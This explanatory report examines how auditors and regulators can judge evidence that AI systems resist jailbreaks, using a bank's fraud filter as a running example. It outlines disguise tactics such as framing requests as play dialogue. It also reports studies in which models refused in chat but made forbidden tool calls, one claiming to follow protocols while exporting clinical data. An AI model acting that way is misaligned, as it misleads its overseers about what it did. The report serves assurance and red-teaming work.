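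Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Jailbreaks used to get help with biological weapons are therefore relevant, unlike those used to get help with ordinary fraud.

A written policy comes closer to satisfying SB 53 than any other law discussed here, because a published policy is a large part of what SB 53 requires, and a screenshot adds little. The law does not prescribe a jailbreak test or a level of resistance, and a developer can describe a fairly weak approach as long as it describes the approach accurately and follows it.

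Liability for false statements gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and the largest may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Suppose a framework contains the sentence "we test our safeguards against expert attackers before every major release". If the developer skipped the test for one release, the state attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the violation. A vaguer sentence, such as "we take jailbreaks seriously", would be much harder to prove false.

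New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

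Neither state has a model-testing power comparable to the one in Article 92. An attorney general would more likely begin with evidence that contradicts a developer's published statement, such as a whistleblower's account, an incident report or an outside researcher's jailbreak. The attorney general could then seek the developer's internal test results and compare them with its public statements.

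### Federal guidance and the White House accord

The US federal government has so far relied mostly on voluntary measures. NIST's guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, second public draft, January 2025), advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, and manage it before and after release. It also recommends having red teams try to get around the safeguards. A developer that produced only a policy and a screenshot would not be following this advice, but NIST could not penalise the developer. The guidance may have more effect indirectly, because a customer can write it into a contract and a court can consult it when deciding what a careful developer would have done.

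The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December.

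Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists steps and deadlines for the AI labs. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

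A company could meet every one of these deadlines with documents, such as a signed contract with an auditor or a written standard. At the first deadline, a buyer will know only that the company has hired an auditor, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The list also does not mention jailbreaks. The accord could still lead to good evidence if the companies give their auditors enough access and the standards require a specific level of resistance to attack.

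The accord gives the government no right to test a model, but the government has other powers. In June 2026, it used export controls over a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which has become law, that would set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

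### Claims in advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a much older rule that applies to companies of all sizes. A company must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim about its product's performance before making it. Under the FTC's policy on advertising substantiation, which dates from the 1980s, a company that advertises a particular level of proof, as in "tests show", must have at least that level. In other cases the FTC considers factors including the type of claim, the consequences if it is false, the cost of gathering evidence and what experts in the field would consider reasonable.

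The FTC applied the rule to an AI product in 2025. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53 per cent, barely better than chance. The FTC alleged that Workado had promoted the tool for all kinds of writing, although the underlying model was trained to classify academic text. The final order bars the company from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence.

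A vendor that calls its filter "jailbreak-resistant" could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the bank's vendor tested its filter on 1,000 plainly worded requests for help with fraud, and the filter blocked 980. If a tester then disguised the same requests and the filter blocked only 530, the vendor's 98% block rate would still be accurate for plainly worded requests. But it would badly mislead customers about jailbreaks, because they would reasonably expect a "jailbreak-resistant" filter to handle disguised requests.

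The vendor could plausibly defend a slogan such as "next-generation safety" as too vague to test, but that defence is weak for "resistant", which implies that the filter stops a meaningful share of the attacks it meets. "Jailbreak-proof" would be riskier still, because it is as absolute as the bank's control.

A policy and a screenshot would not provide a reasonable basis for either phrase. They could support only the claim "our product includes an input filter". To support "jailbreak-resistant", the vendor would want results from testing the version on sale against the kinds of disguised requests its customers are likely to face. It would need these results before the advertisement appeared.

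The FTC can demand a company's documents and have experts assess its evidence, but it does not approve advertisements in advance. A weak claim may therefore go unchallenged for years until a customer or competitor complains or somebody publishes a test that contradicts it. The FTC also has no authority over banks, so in this example it could pursue the filter's vendor, but banking regulators would have to handle the bank's own advertising.

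The vendor can reduce its exposure by making a narrower claim, such as "In October 2026, version 4 blocked 94 of 100 disguised fraud requests, with ten attempts at each". This is less attractive on a website than "jailbreak-resistant", but the vendor could substantiate it with one well-documented test, which the bank could repeat.

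## Written policies as evidence

Many of the schemes and laws above call for a written policy. For the bank's agent, a misuse policy might set out what the agent must not do, who is responsible for preventing it, how many failures the bank will tolerate and how quickly staff must respond to each failure. An auditor who reads it can confirm that the bank has made these decisions, and a regulator or customer can later hold the bank to them.

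The decisions in a written policy also give testers a standard for judging results. Suppose a tester sends the agent 200 disguised requests for help with fraud and gets a usable script from three, or 1.5 per cent. The agent passes if the policy sets a limit of two per cent and fails if the limit is one per cent. If the policy sets no limit, the tester can only report the rate.

The tester also needs a clear prohibition to decide which answers count as failures. A customer worried about her father might ask how fraudsters talk pensioners into revealing their passcodes, and a helpful answer would describe some of the tactics in a fraudster's script. Unless the bank has decided which answers to prohibit, one tester might count that answer as a failure and another as good service.

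A carelessly worded policy can distort test results. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against the behaviour rules their developers publish. One OpenAI rule required models to try to prevent imminent harm by giving a disclaimer and generic advice. Most models scored badly on it, in one case because they explained how to perform CPR. Those answers arguably served the rule's purpose better than a disclaimer would have, but the scoring models applied the rule as worded. If the bank's policy simply banned "discussing fraud", an agent that warned customers about scams would fail for much the same reason.

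### What an auditor can check by reading

Suppose the bank's policy contains the five sentences below. An auditor would learn different things from reading the text, looking at the bank's records and attacking the agent.

| Sentence in the policy | From the text | From records | From an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The agent must not help anyone deceive a person out of money or passcodes, however they word the request." | The rule exists and covers disguised requests | Whether staff acted on the breaches they knew about | Whether the agent obeys the rule |
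| "The head of fraud prevention is responsible for this policy." | Who is responsible | Whether she makes the decisions | Nothing |
| "Staff review every serious alert within four hours." | The deadline | Whether staff met it | Whether a successful jailbreak raises an alert |
| "We do not release a version if more than one per cent of disguised fraud requests succeed in our test." | The limit | Whether the bank tested each version and kept to the limit | Whether the bank's test was hard enough |
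| "Our safeguards withstand determined attackers." | That the bank makes this claim | Very little | Whether it holds for the attacks tried |

Records can show whether staff met the four-hour deadline. But the monitoring software raises no alert for a jailbreak it does not recognise, so staff could meet the deadline every time and still miss every successful request for a fraud script.

An auditor can see just by reading the release limit that it does not specify the size of the test. If two per cent of disguised requests succeed, twice the limit, a test of 20 requests would still find no failures about two times out of three, and the bank would release the version.

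Reading the policy cannot show whether its claim about determined attackers is true, although a hurried assessor might view the policy more favourably for including it. HITRUST limits the effect of this mistake by scoring policy separately, so credit for the written rule does not count towards implementation.

### How far practice departs from the text

The White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. The commitments included having people inside and outside each company attack its models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per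 cent.

The indicator most relevant to jailbreaks is whether a company's red-teaming covered all the risks named in the commitment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it. The other 14 companies may have done the work privately, because a zero means only that the researchers did not find adequate public evidence. The positive scores are also limited as evidence, since they are based entirely on what the companies published about themselves. On the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, 14 companies got full marks, in many cases because they did not make models that produce either.

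Vague promises make this kind of scoring difficult. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores. Ambiguous wording was a main source of their disagreements.

More recent policies have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. The benchmark was deliberately demanding for a young industry, and Anthropic, which scored highest, has since revised its framework. But every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which is the part a tester most needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* similarly notes that companies' risk thresholds are often implicit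 in the responses they choose.

Stelling and colleagues took the frameworks at face value, so their scores do not show whether anybody's safeguards resist jailbreaks. They do report that xAI clearly departed from a written commitment to share evaluation results when it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. An earlier draft of xAI's framework also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its hacking abilities. An auditor who read only the final version would have had no threshold to compare with those results, so auditors have good reason to ask for earlier drafts as well.

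Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models follow their developers' published rules. They wrote 20 prompts for each rule, had the developer's model answer them, and used the same model to judge whether its answers complied. On average, Anthropic's models followed their developer's rules 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. The researchers chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers, so these figures do not estimate how often the models break rules in ordinary use. They are even less useful as estimates of jailbreak resistance, because many of the rules concerned tone or style, nobody was trying to get around a safeguard, and developers have since replaced the models. Still, the models often broke published rules without an attacker's help, and would presumably break them more often under attack.

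*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) comes closer to jailbreaking because it includes reworded requests. Four models each produced a rule that they would always refuse to give advice on poisoning animals. Once the researchers added paraphrases and further harmful variants, the models' scores for consistency with that rule ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. An assessor who compared only the stated rules would have rated the four models equally. However, the rules came from the models rather than from company policies, and a determined attacker would go further than paraphrasing.

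### New York's audit of document reviews

An assessor can also read documents badly. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of the results. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

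DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it or consult the city's technology office.

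Both counts came from reviewing documents, so the gap between them reflects the difference between a cursory review and a careful one. It does not prove that documents hide problems. Nobody knows how many more problems the auditors would have found by testing the hiring tools.

Another part of the audit is closer to an adversarial test. The auditors called the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools, and the hotline misrouted 75 per cent of the calls, which never reached the department. The auditors could not have learned this from a description of the complaints process.

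Only some of this applies to jailbreaks. A careful reader can notice when a bias audit leaves out a figure, such as the rate at which a tool selects men or women. But a misuse policy contains no test results, so reading it would not show that the agent will write a fraud script when someone asks for it as dialogue in a play. The department has agreed to add interviews and tool demonstrations to its enforcement where appropriate, which should help it find problems that the documents do not reveal.

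### Why policies are still worth reading

Written policies are cheap to review. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits, which rely mainly on interviews, documents and walkthroughs of procedures, as the least expensive kind of audit for an AI developer. Findings from these audits also stay current the longest. A policy is of little use to an attacker, so a company has less reason to withhold it than a list of successful jailbreaks.

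Policies are also easy to compare. Stelling and colleagues used the same 65 questions to assess 12 companies' frameworks without access to any of their systems. Comparing the companies' safeguards would have required a separate set of attacks for each company. Precise policies have legal value too, since a company that misstates its compliance with a published framework may face penalties.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that significant gaps in a company's governance may be clues to gaps in its technical safeguards, because management failures often come before technical ones. For example, if the bank's policy does not name anyone who can approve changes to the fraud filter, an engineer may have loosened the filter after honest customers complained. The auditor would then have good reason to check the filter's settings.

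A missing policy is much better evidence of weakness than a well-written policy is of strength. Gomez and colleagues point out that the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach, but it failed to patch known vulnerabilities and attackers exploited them. They also cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Reading policies is therefore a sensible way to decide where to look harder, but a good policy is a poor reason to skip further checks.

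### Whether the policy ever changed a decision

To test whether a company uses its policy, Gomez and colleagues suggest that internal auditors look for documented cases where the company's safety framework stopped or materially changed a decision to develop or release a model.

The bank might have a good example from March, when four of 100 disguised fraud requests succeeded against a new version of the agent. The policy allows only one, so the head of fraud prevention refused to approve the release. Engineers spent nine days improving the filter, and the bank released the agent after no requests succeeded in a second test. The auditor could check this account against both test reports, the release log and the emails from a product manager who wanted to launch on time. The emails might be the most persuasive evidence, because people seldom argue about a policy that has no effect.

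A company that cannot offer an example may still take its policy seriously. The policy may be new, or engineers may fix problems early because they know the limit. A company can also pick a flattering example, such as a one-day delay that it needed anyway.

The auditor can address both difficulties by starting from a complete list of releases and asking for the test results for each. Gomez and colleagues suggest similar checks, such as comparing release decisions with the company's numerical limits and searching board minutes for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. If three of the bank's 11 releases went ahead after exceeding the limit, the limit was not binding. If all 11 were well below it, the auditor should ask how hard the tests were.

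Customers can rarely make these checks themselves, because the checks require internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the second level, auditors would read release checklists and decision records and interview staff about how they make decisions in practice.

Even a convincing example shows only that managers act on the results they receive. If the bank's March test had been too easy, the head of fraud prevention would have approved the release in good faith.

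## Screenshots, configuration records and logs

The bank's misuse policy sets out what the agent should do. To show that it has installed something to enforce the policy, the bank will probably send its auditor a screenshot of the fraud filter's settings. Such a screenshot is also the core evidence in the myctrl.tools copy of AIUC-1's input-filtering control. Suppose the screenshot, taken on June 10, shows the fraud category switched on, the action set to "block" and the threshold set to 0.9.

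### What has to be true of the image

How far the auditor can rely on this image depends on where it came from, when it was captured, which version of the system it came from, and who could have altered it. It supports the bank's control only if five conditions are met.

| Condition | How it might be false | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The image is genuine | Somebody edited the picture, or changed the text in the browser before capturing it | Open the dashboard independently |
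| It shows the production system | An engineer captured the test system, whose dashboard looks the same | Match the account number with the one that serves customers |
| It shows the version now running | Somebody saved new settings, but the live filter still uses the old ones | Ask the running filter for its settings |
| The filter covers every route to the model | The bank connected it to the website but not to the mobile app | Compare the messages the filter scored with those the model received |
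| Nobody changed the settings afterwards | In July an engineer raised the threshold to 0.97 because honest customers had complained | Read the change history |

Most of these failures can happen without dishonesty. Small doubts about each condition also add up. An auditor who is 95 per cent sure of each of the five conditions, and has no reason to think they are correlated, should be only about 77 per cent sure that all five hold (0.95^5).

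Auditors do not normally examine images for signs of forgery. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, does not require auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do more work if something suggests that a document is false or was altered without disclosure. A clean-looking screenshot would give no such warning. Screenshots offered as proof of a successful jailbreak need the same checks.

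A screenshot is especially poor evidence that the filter covers every route, because the dashboard displays only what happens at the filter. Suppose the developer bills the bank for 1.2 million calls to the model in June, but the filter's records show only 900,000 messages scored. The other 300,000 calls may have bypassed the filter through the mobile app, or the filter may have timed out and the bank's software sent the messages on unscored. The gap could also be harmless, for example if single messages triggered several calls. The auditor would need to compare the two totals to notice the gap, and then ask what caused it.

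### Why a perfect screenshot leaves the miss rate unknown

Suppose the screenshot passes every check. The bank runs the agent on its Irish and Portuguese websites with the same filter and settings, so screenshots of the two configurations would be identical. But the filter's maker trained it almost entirely on English examples. If someone sent 1,000 disguised fraud requests to each site, the filter would miss 20 on the Irish site and 400 on the Portuguese site.

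This can happen because the threshold is only a cut-off applied to the score the filter gives each message. A request for a fraud script, disguised as dialogue in a play, might score 0.96 in English and 0.85 in Portuguese. With the threshold at 0.9, the filter blocks the English version and passes the Portuguese one to the model. Lowering the Portuguese threshold to 0.8 would catch this request but also block more messages from honest customers. The bank cannot choose a sensible threshold until it has run the filter on messages that people have already labelled.

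The screenshot would look the same whether the miss rate was 2 per cent or 40 per cent, so an auditor who thought the two rates equally likely before seeing it should still think so afterwards.

The model may also refuse requests that the filter lets through, so the agent may help with fraud less often than the filter misses it. If the model refused nine in ten of those requests on both sites, the attackers would get two scripts from the Irish site and 40 from the Portuguese one. The screenshot doesn't show those refusals either.

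Screenshots are better at revealing problems. If the image showed the action set to "warn" instead of "block", or the fraud category switched off, the auditor could conclude within a minute that the filter was not blocking what it should. A screenshot is therefore worth requesting before anyone pays for a test, since it costs almost nothing.

### What a log of blocked messages can count

The bank might offer its log of blocked messages as better evidence. A log with entries from every day in June shows that the filter was running and blocked real messages. The auditor can read some entries to check that they were requests for help with fraud, not questions from worried customers about scams.

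The number of blocks does not show how many requests the filter missed. Suppose the logs for an Irish site and a Portuguese site each record 300 blocked requests for disguised fraud in June. If the Irish site's filter catches 98 per cent of such requests, attackers made about 306 attempts and six got through. If the Portuguese site's filter catches 60 per cent, they made about 500 attempts and 200 got through. If blocks then fell by half in July, the attackers might have given up or found wording that gets past the filter.

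The auditor has to look outside the log for attacks missing from it, just as they would look outside a company's books for unrecorded debts.

The auditor can also plant attacks by sending disguised requests through ordinary customer accounts, without warning the staff who run the filter. The auditor keeps a private list of what was sent and when, then compares it with the log. If a request is missing from the log, either the filter missed it or the logging failed, and the agent's reply will usually show which. Fifty requests to each site would be enough to tell the sites apart, because the filter would miss an average of one on the Irish site and 20 on the Portuguese site.

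Planted requests can also help the auditor estimate the number of real attempts from the log. If the auditor knows that the filter catches about 60 per cent of disguised requests in Portuguese, 300 blocks suggest about 500 attempts. This works only if the planted requests resemble the real ones. A planted set built around plays and stories will not give a miss rate for requests that fraudsters spread over twenty harmless-looking messages. Similarly, under the PCAOB standard, financial auditors who pick items because of some characteristic, such as a history of error, cannot project the results to everything else.

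The auditor can also read messages that the filter allowed, to find disguises they would not have thought of. Reading at random is slow, though. If 100,000 conversations contain ten successful attacks, the auditor would have to read about 6,700 to have an even chance of finding at least one. It is quicker to concentrate on conversations that look suspicious, such as those that scored just below the threshold or came from accounts the filter had blocked before. If there are 500 such conversations and they contain six of the ten attacks, the auditor would find those six by reading all 500.

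That targeted search is a good way to find failures, but it does not give a failure rate, for the reason stated in the PCAOB standard. It also tends to miss the best-disguised attacks, which score as completely innocent. The auditor could run a second filter over all 100,000 conversations, but if it was trained on examples similar to the first filter's, it may miss similar attacks. A sensible review would combine a targeted search with a smaller random sample.

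Both kinds of reading are possible only if the bank kept the allowed messages. Many companies will have deleted them for privacy reasons, or recorded only the flagged ones. Gomez and colleagues say one advantage of auditing live systems is that it can show whether logging captures the relevant interactions.

### Information supplied by the audited company

The bank supplies both the screenshot and the log, and it wants to pass. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who uses information the company produced should test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure that. The auditor should also consider whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose.

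To test the June log's accuracy, the auditor picks entries and traces them back to the original conversations. To test its completeness, the auditor takes messages that the filter is known to have blocked, including some of the planted ones, and looks for them in the log. A log that labels every entry "policy violation" would not be detailed enough, because nobody could tell the fraud requests from the swearing.

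A newer paragraph of the standard, which applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, covers electronic information that the company received from somebody else (PCAOB, 2025). For example, the bank might forward a report in which the filter's vendor gives a catch rate of 98 per cent. The auditor should find out how the bank received and stored the report and whether anybody modified it on the way, then test the report for modifications or test the bank's controls over such files. An unmodified report might still give a catch rate for English only.

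These rules govern audits of listed companies' accounts, so a certifier of AI products does not have to follow them. They are still a reasonable standard, since a bank has much the same reasons to overstate how well its filter works as to overstate its financial health.

The auditor can avoid some of this work by using a read-only account on the production system to query the running filter for its current threshold and action. This rules out an edited image, the wrong environment and an outdated version, but it shows the settings only at the moment of the query.

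A full configuration export contains details that may not fit on one screen, such as the settings for each route, what happens when the filter times out, and who last changed the threshold. But an export is usually a text file, which is easier to edit than an image, so the auditor should run the export or watch somebody run it.

To cover a whole year, the auditor needs a dated series of configuration records. Daily exports would show, for example, that the filter's threshold was 0.97 from July 11 to July 29. They would miss a change that an engineer made and reversed between two exports, but a complete change history would include it. The history is convincing only if the people who can change the filter cannot also edit the history.

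### Fingerprints and attestation

Suppose an agent did well when a skilled team attacked it in March, and in November the auditor wants to know whether customers are using the same agent. Version names are weak evidence, because somebody can change a component and keep the name.

A cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file, is stronger evidence. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same one. The March testers would record hashes for the filter, its settings and the agent's standing instructions. If the auditor computes the same hashes from the deployed files in November, those files are the same as the ones tested in March.

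The bank cannot do this for the underlying model, because the developer holds the weights. It has to rely on the developer to publish a hash or promise that a named version never changes. A mismatch also doesn't show whether a change matters, because correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions changes their hash just as deleting the rule against fraud would. The bank and the auditor should therefore agree beforehand which changes require a new test.

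The bank could also compute the hashes from the right files while running different ones. Hardware attestation is meant to detect this. A security feature in the processor hashes the software as it loads, then signs the result with a key that the computer's operator cannot extract. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the hash with the one from March. The auditor also sends a fresh random number, which the hardware must include in what it signs, so that the bank cannot reuse an old result.

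The TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) project aims to standardise records of this kind for AI agents. OPAQUE, a company that protects data during processing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. According to Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026), TRACE combines six existing industry standards. Each "Trust Record" contains evidence of the model that ran, its environment, the class of data involved, and the governance rules that were supposed to apply.

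OPAQUE justifies the project by arguing that written policies and sandbox configurations "do not, by themselves, prove which controls remained in force". It was commenting on an intrusion at Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's systems, but the bank's June screenshot does not prove this either. TRACE is still new. Decipher reports nearly 135,000 downloads of its software library in ten weeks, but downloads do not show how many auditors have accepted a Trust Record as evidence.

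These methods improve provenance but don't measure how well a filter works. The Irish and Portuguese sites run the same filter with the same settings, so their hashes would match and both could produce valid attestations, even though the filter misses 20 times as many disguised requests in Portuguese. Matching hashes help the auditor judge performance only if the filter has been tested. If the March team tested both languages, matching hashes let the auditor apply its findings to the agent that customers use in November, with some allowance for attacks invented since.

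### The allegations against Delve

Provenance matters most when someone may be supplying false evidence. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other certifications, of fabricating evidence for hundreds of clients. The allegations concern ordinary data security rather than jailbreaks, but a vendor could falsify evidence about a fraud filter as easily as evidence about laptops.

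DeepDelver (2026), writing in *Delve* as an employee of one of those clients, alleged that the platform offered forms already filled with evidence, which clients could accept with a click. These allegedly included minutes of board meetings that never took place, three security incidents for a simulation and ten standard risks. Most of the "integrations", which were supposed to collect evidence from a client's systems automatically, were allegedly just forms for uploading screenshots. In one of DeepDelver's examples, a policy stated that the company managed its employees' devices with central software, but the actual process was to manually take a screenshot of a Mac's firewall settings.

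The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then approved them without proper checks. The writer relied partly on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to clients' reports. According to Development Corporate, the investigation found identical boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors, in 99.8 per cent of 494 SOC 2 reports.

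Delve denied wrongdoing. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It described the ready-made minutes, policies and forms as templates that customers are responsible for reviewing and changing, and argued that reports based on the same standards will naturally overlap. It also said it had more than 120 automated integrations. One of the founders complained of "cherry-picked screenshots", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), and the company attributed the leak to an attacker who had posed as a customer.

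The complaint about screenshots is reasonable in principle, because critics and companies can both pick the screens that best support their case, even if every image is genuine.

In early April Delve and its backer, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, parted ways. Infinity Compliance (2026) reports that Delve's chief executive apologised, acknowledged operational gaps during rapid growth, and offered every customer a free repeat audit and penetration test and a new network of auditors. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced moves to rival platforms.

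Both sides agree that Delve supplied ready-made documents, and Delve says it provided a draft report before the auditors tested the controls. They disagree about whether customers submitted those documents as records of things that never happened, and whether the auditors did any real testing. DeepDelver makes the damaging admission that the writer's own employer adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate, but the account is anonymous. Neither The Tech nor Infinity Compliance reports a finding by a court or regulator. The apology and the repeat audits are consistent with either fraud or careless work by a company that grew too fast.

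An auditor would need evidence from outside the documents to settle the dispute. If a company signs template board minutes without holding the meeting, the minutes are false evidence, but they look the same as genuine ones. The auditor would have to ask the directors what they discussed or check their calendars for the meeting. Similarly, to check the bank's written reasons for setting its fraud filter's threshold at 0.9, the auditor would have to ask for the scored messages on which those reasons were based.

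Reviewers can also compare evidence across clients. In May 2026 the AICPA alerted the reviewers who check audit firms' work to the risk of SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, risk assessments and sample sizes. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), which does not mention Delve, explains that reading a single engagement file is often not enough to detect this. Where the risk looks high, reviewers may select several engagements, often about five, and compare the reports. They may find, for example, that a bank's seemingly thoughtful explanation of its threshold also appears in four other companies' files.

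## Product demonstrations

A settings screenshot shows how the bank configured its filter. In a demonstration, the auditor sees the agent refuse a request for help with fraud.

A typical session might last half an hour. The bank's product manager shares her screen, opens the agent and asks for a script that would talk a pensioner into revealing their passcode. The agent declines and links to the bank's advice on scams. She tries four more requests, one of them framed as a story, and the agent declines those too, so the auditor writes down "refused five out of five".

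### Where choice enters

The product manager chose the five requests. She had probably tried them before showing the product to the auditor and dropped any that went badly. Even without a rehearsal, people tend to think of blunt examples, which may be the easiest for the agent. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each. In an exploratory analysis, prompts with obvious words such as "bomb" or "hack" got more consistent verdicts than the rest, though the correlation was weak.

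She also chose the build, meaning the version and configuration of the agent on her screen. It might have a stricter filter threshold or longer standing instructions than the live agent. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the instructions can matter. The study tested five models that could call tools, which trigger actions in other software, such as a wire transfer. It took the harmful requests that each model refused in chat, gave the model matching requests along with the tools, and counted how often it made a forbidden call. Gemma 3 27B did so for 25 per cent of the requests with neutral instructions and 3 per cent with explicit safety reminders. For Qwen3-14B, the reminders reduced the rate from 63 to 39 per cent. If the bank added such reminders only for the demonstration, the auditor could see a much safer agent than the one its customers use.

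She then tried each request once. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can be refused on one attempt and answered on the next. Larsen sorted the replies from 20 runs of each prompt into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of prompts did not get the same verdict every time. A presenter can make the agent more consistent by lowering its "temperature", the setting that controls the randomness, but this doesn't remove the problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5 per cent with the temperature at zero.

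Finally, the presenter decided what counted as a refusal. The agent might decline to write the script and then describe, in useful detail, how a character in a play would make the call. Careful judges disagree about such answers. The two AI models that Larsen used as judges gave the same label 89 per cent of the time. A presenter who wants a good result will probably count doubtful answers as refusals.

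An agent may also refuse a request on screen and still act on it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a model that said it had to follow data protection protocols while making forbidden calls to retrieve clinical data and export a document. In tests of five models by Gupta and colleagues, 10 to 52 per cent of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools. The wording of each request differed between the two versions, because the second named the tools. The scoring rules also wrongly flagged 1.4 to 3.4 per cent of harmless runs, too few to explain most of the gap. If the bank's agent can start a payment or change a customer's phone number, the auditor needs to see the log of its actions as well as the conversation.

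### What a run of refusals can support

A single genuine failure refutes the claim that the agent always refuses to help with fraud. Bureau of AI's *How to Validate a Scary AI Red Team Result* lists what would make such a failure credible. Testers should record the prompts, model version, date, settings and interface so that others can rerun the test. They should also write the scoring rules beforehand, use independent graders and report how often the failure recurs. If the auditor finds such a failure but the bank's own test report shows none, the PCAOB standard would require the auditor to do further work to resolve the conflict.

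A run of refusals is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the requests that would have succeeded may not have come up. Statistics can put a number on this if the attempts are independent and somebody drew them at random from all the requests that the claim covers. If the agent fails at a rate p, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95 per cent confidence bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

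(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three and use it when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no events does not show that a treatment is harmless.

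| Refusals in a row, with no failures | Failure rates still compatible with the result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 60 | up to 4.9% |
| 300 | up to 1.0% |
| 3,000 | up to 0.1% |

An auditor who sees five refusals can rule out very little. Even an agent that helps with one request in eight would refuse 20 in a row about 7 per cent of the time. It takes 299 refusals without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent helps with fewer than 1 per cent of requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure.

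The bank could make its claim easier to support by dropping the word "always". Kaur compares two possible failure rates, 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, in a test of 520 prompts. A result with no failures favours the lower rate by about 14 to one. A single failure still favours it by about seven to one, because a model with a 1 per cent failure rate would be expected to fail about five times. A bank could therefore still support a claim of a failure rate below 1 per cent after one bad answer in a large test. Twenty refusals would be weak evidence for that claim, since they favour the lower rate by only about 1.1 to one.

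### Why the bound flatters a demonstration

The calculation assumes a random sample of requests. Suppose the product manager tries 40 disguised requests before the meeting. The agent writes a script for ten of them, and she shows the auditor 20 of the 30 that it refused. The agent failed a quarter of the time in rehearsal, yet the formula gives an upper bound of 14 per cent for the 20 requests the auditor saw. She may not think of this as cheating, because people normally demonstrate a product with examples that work.

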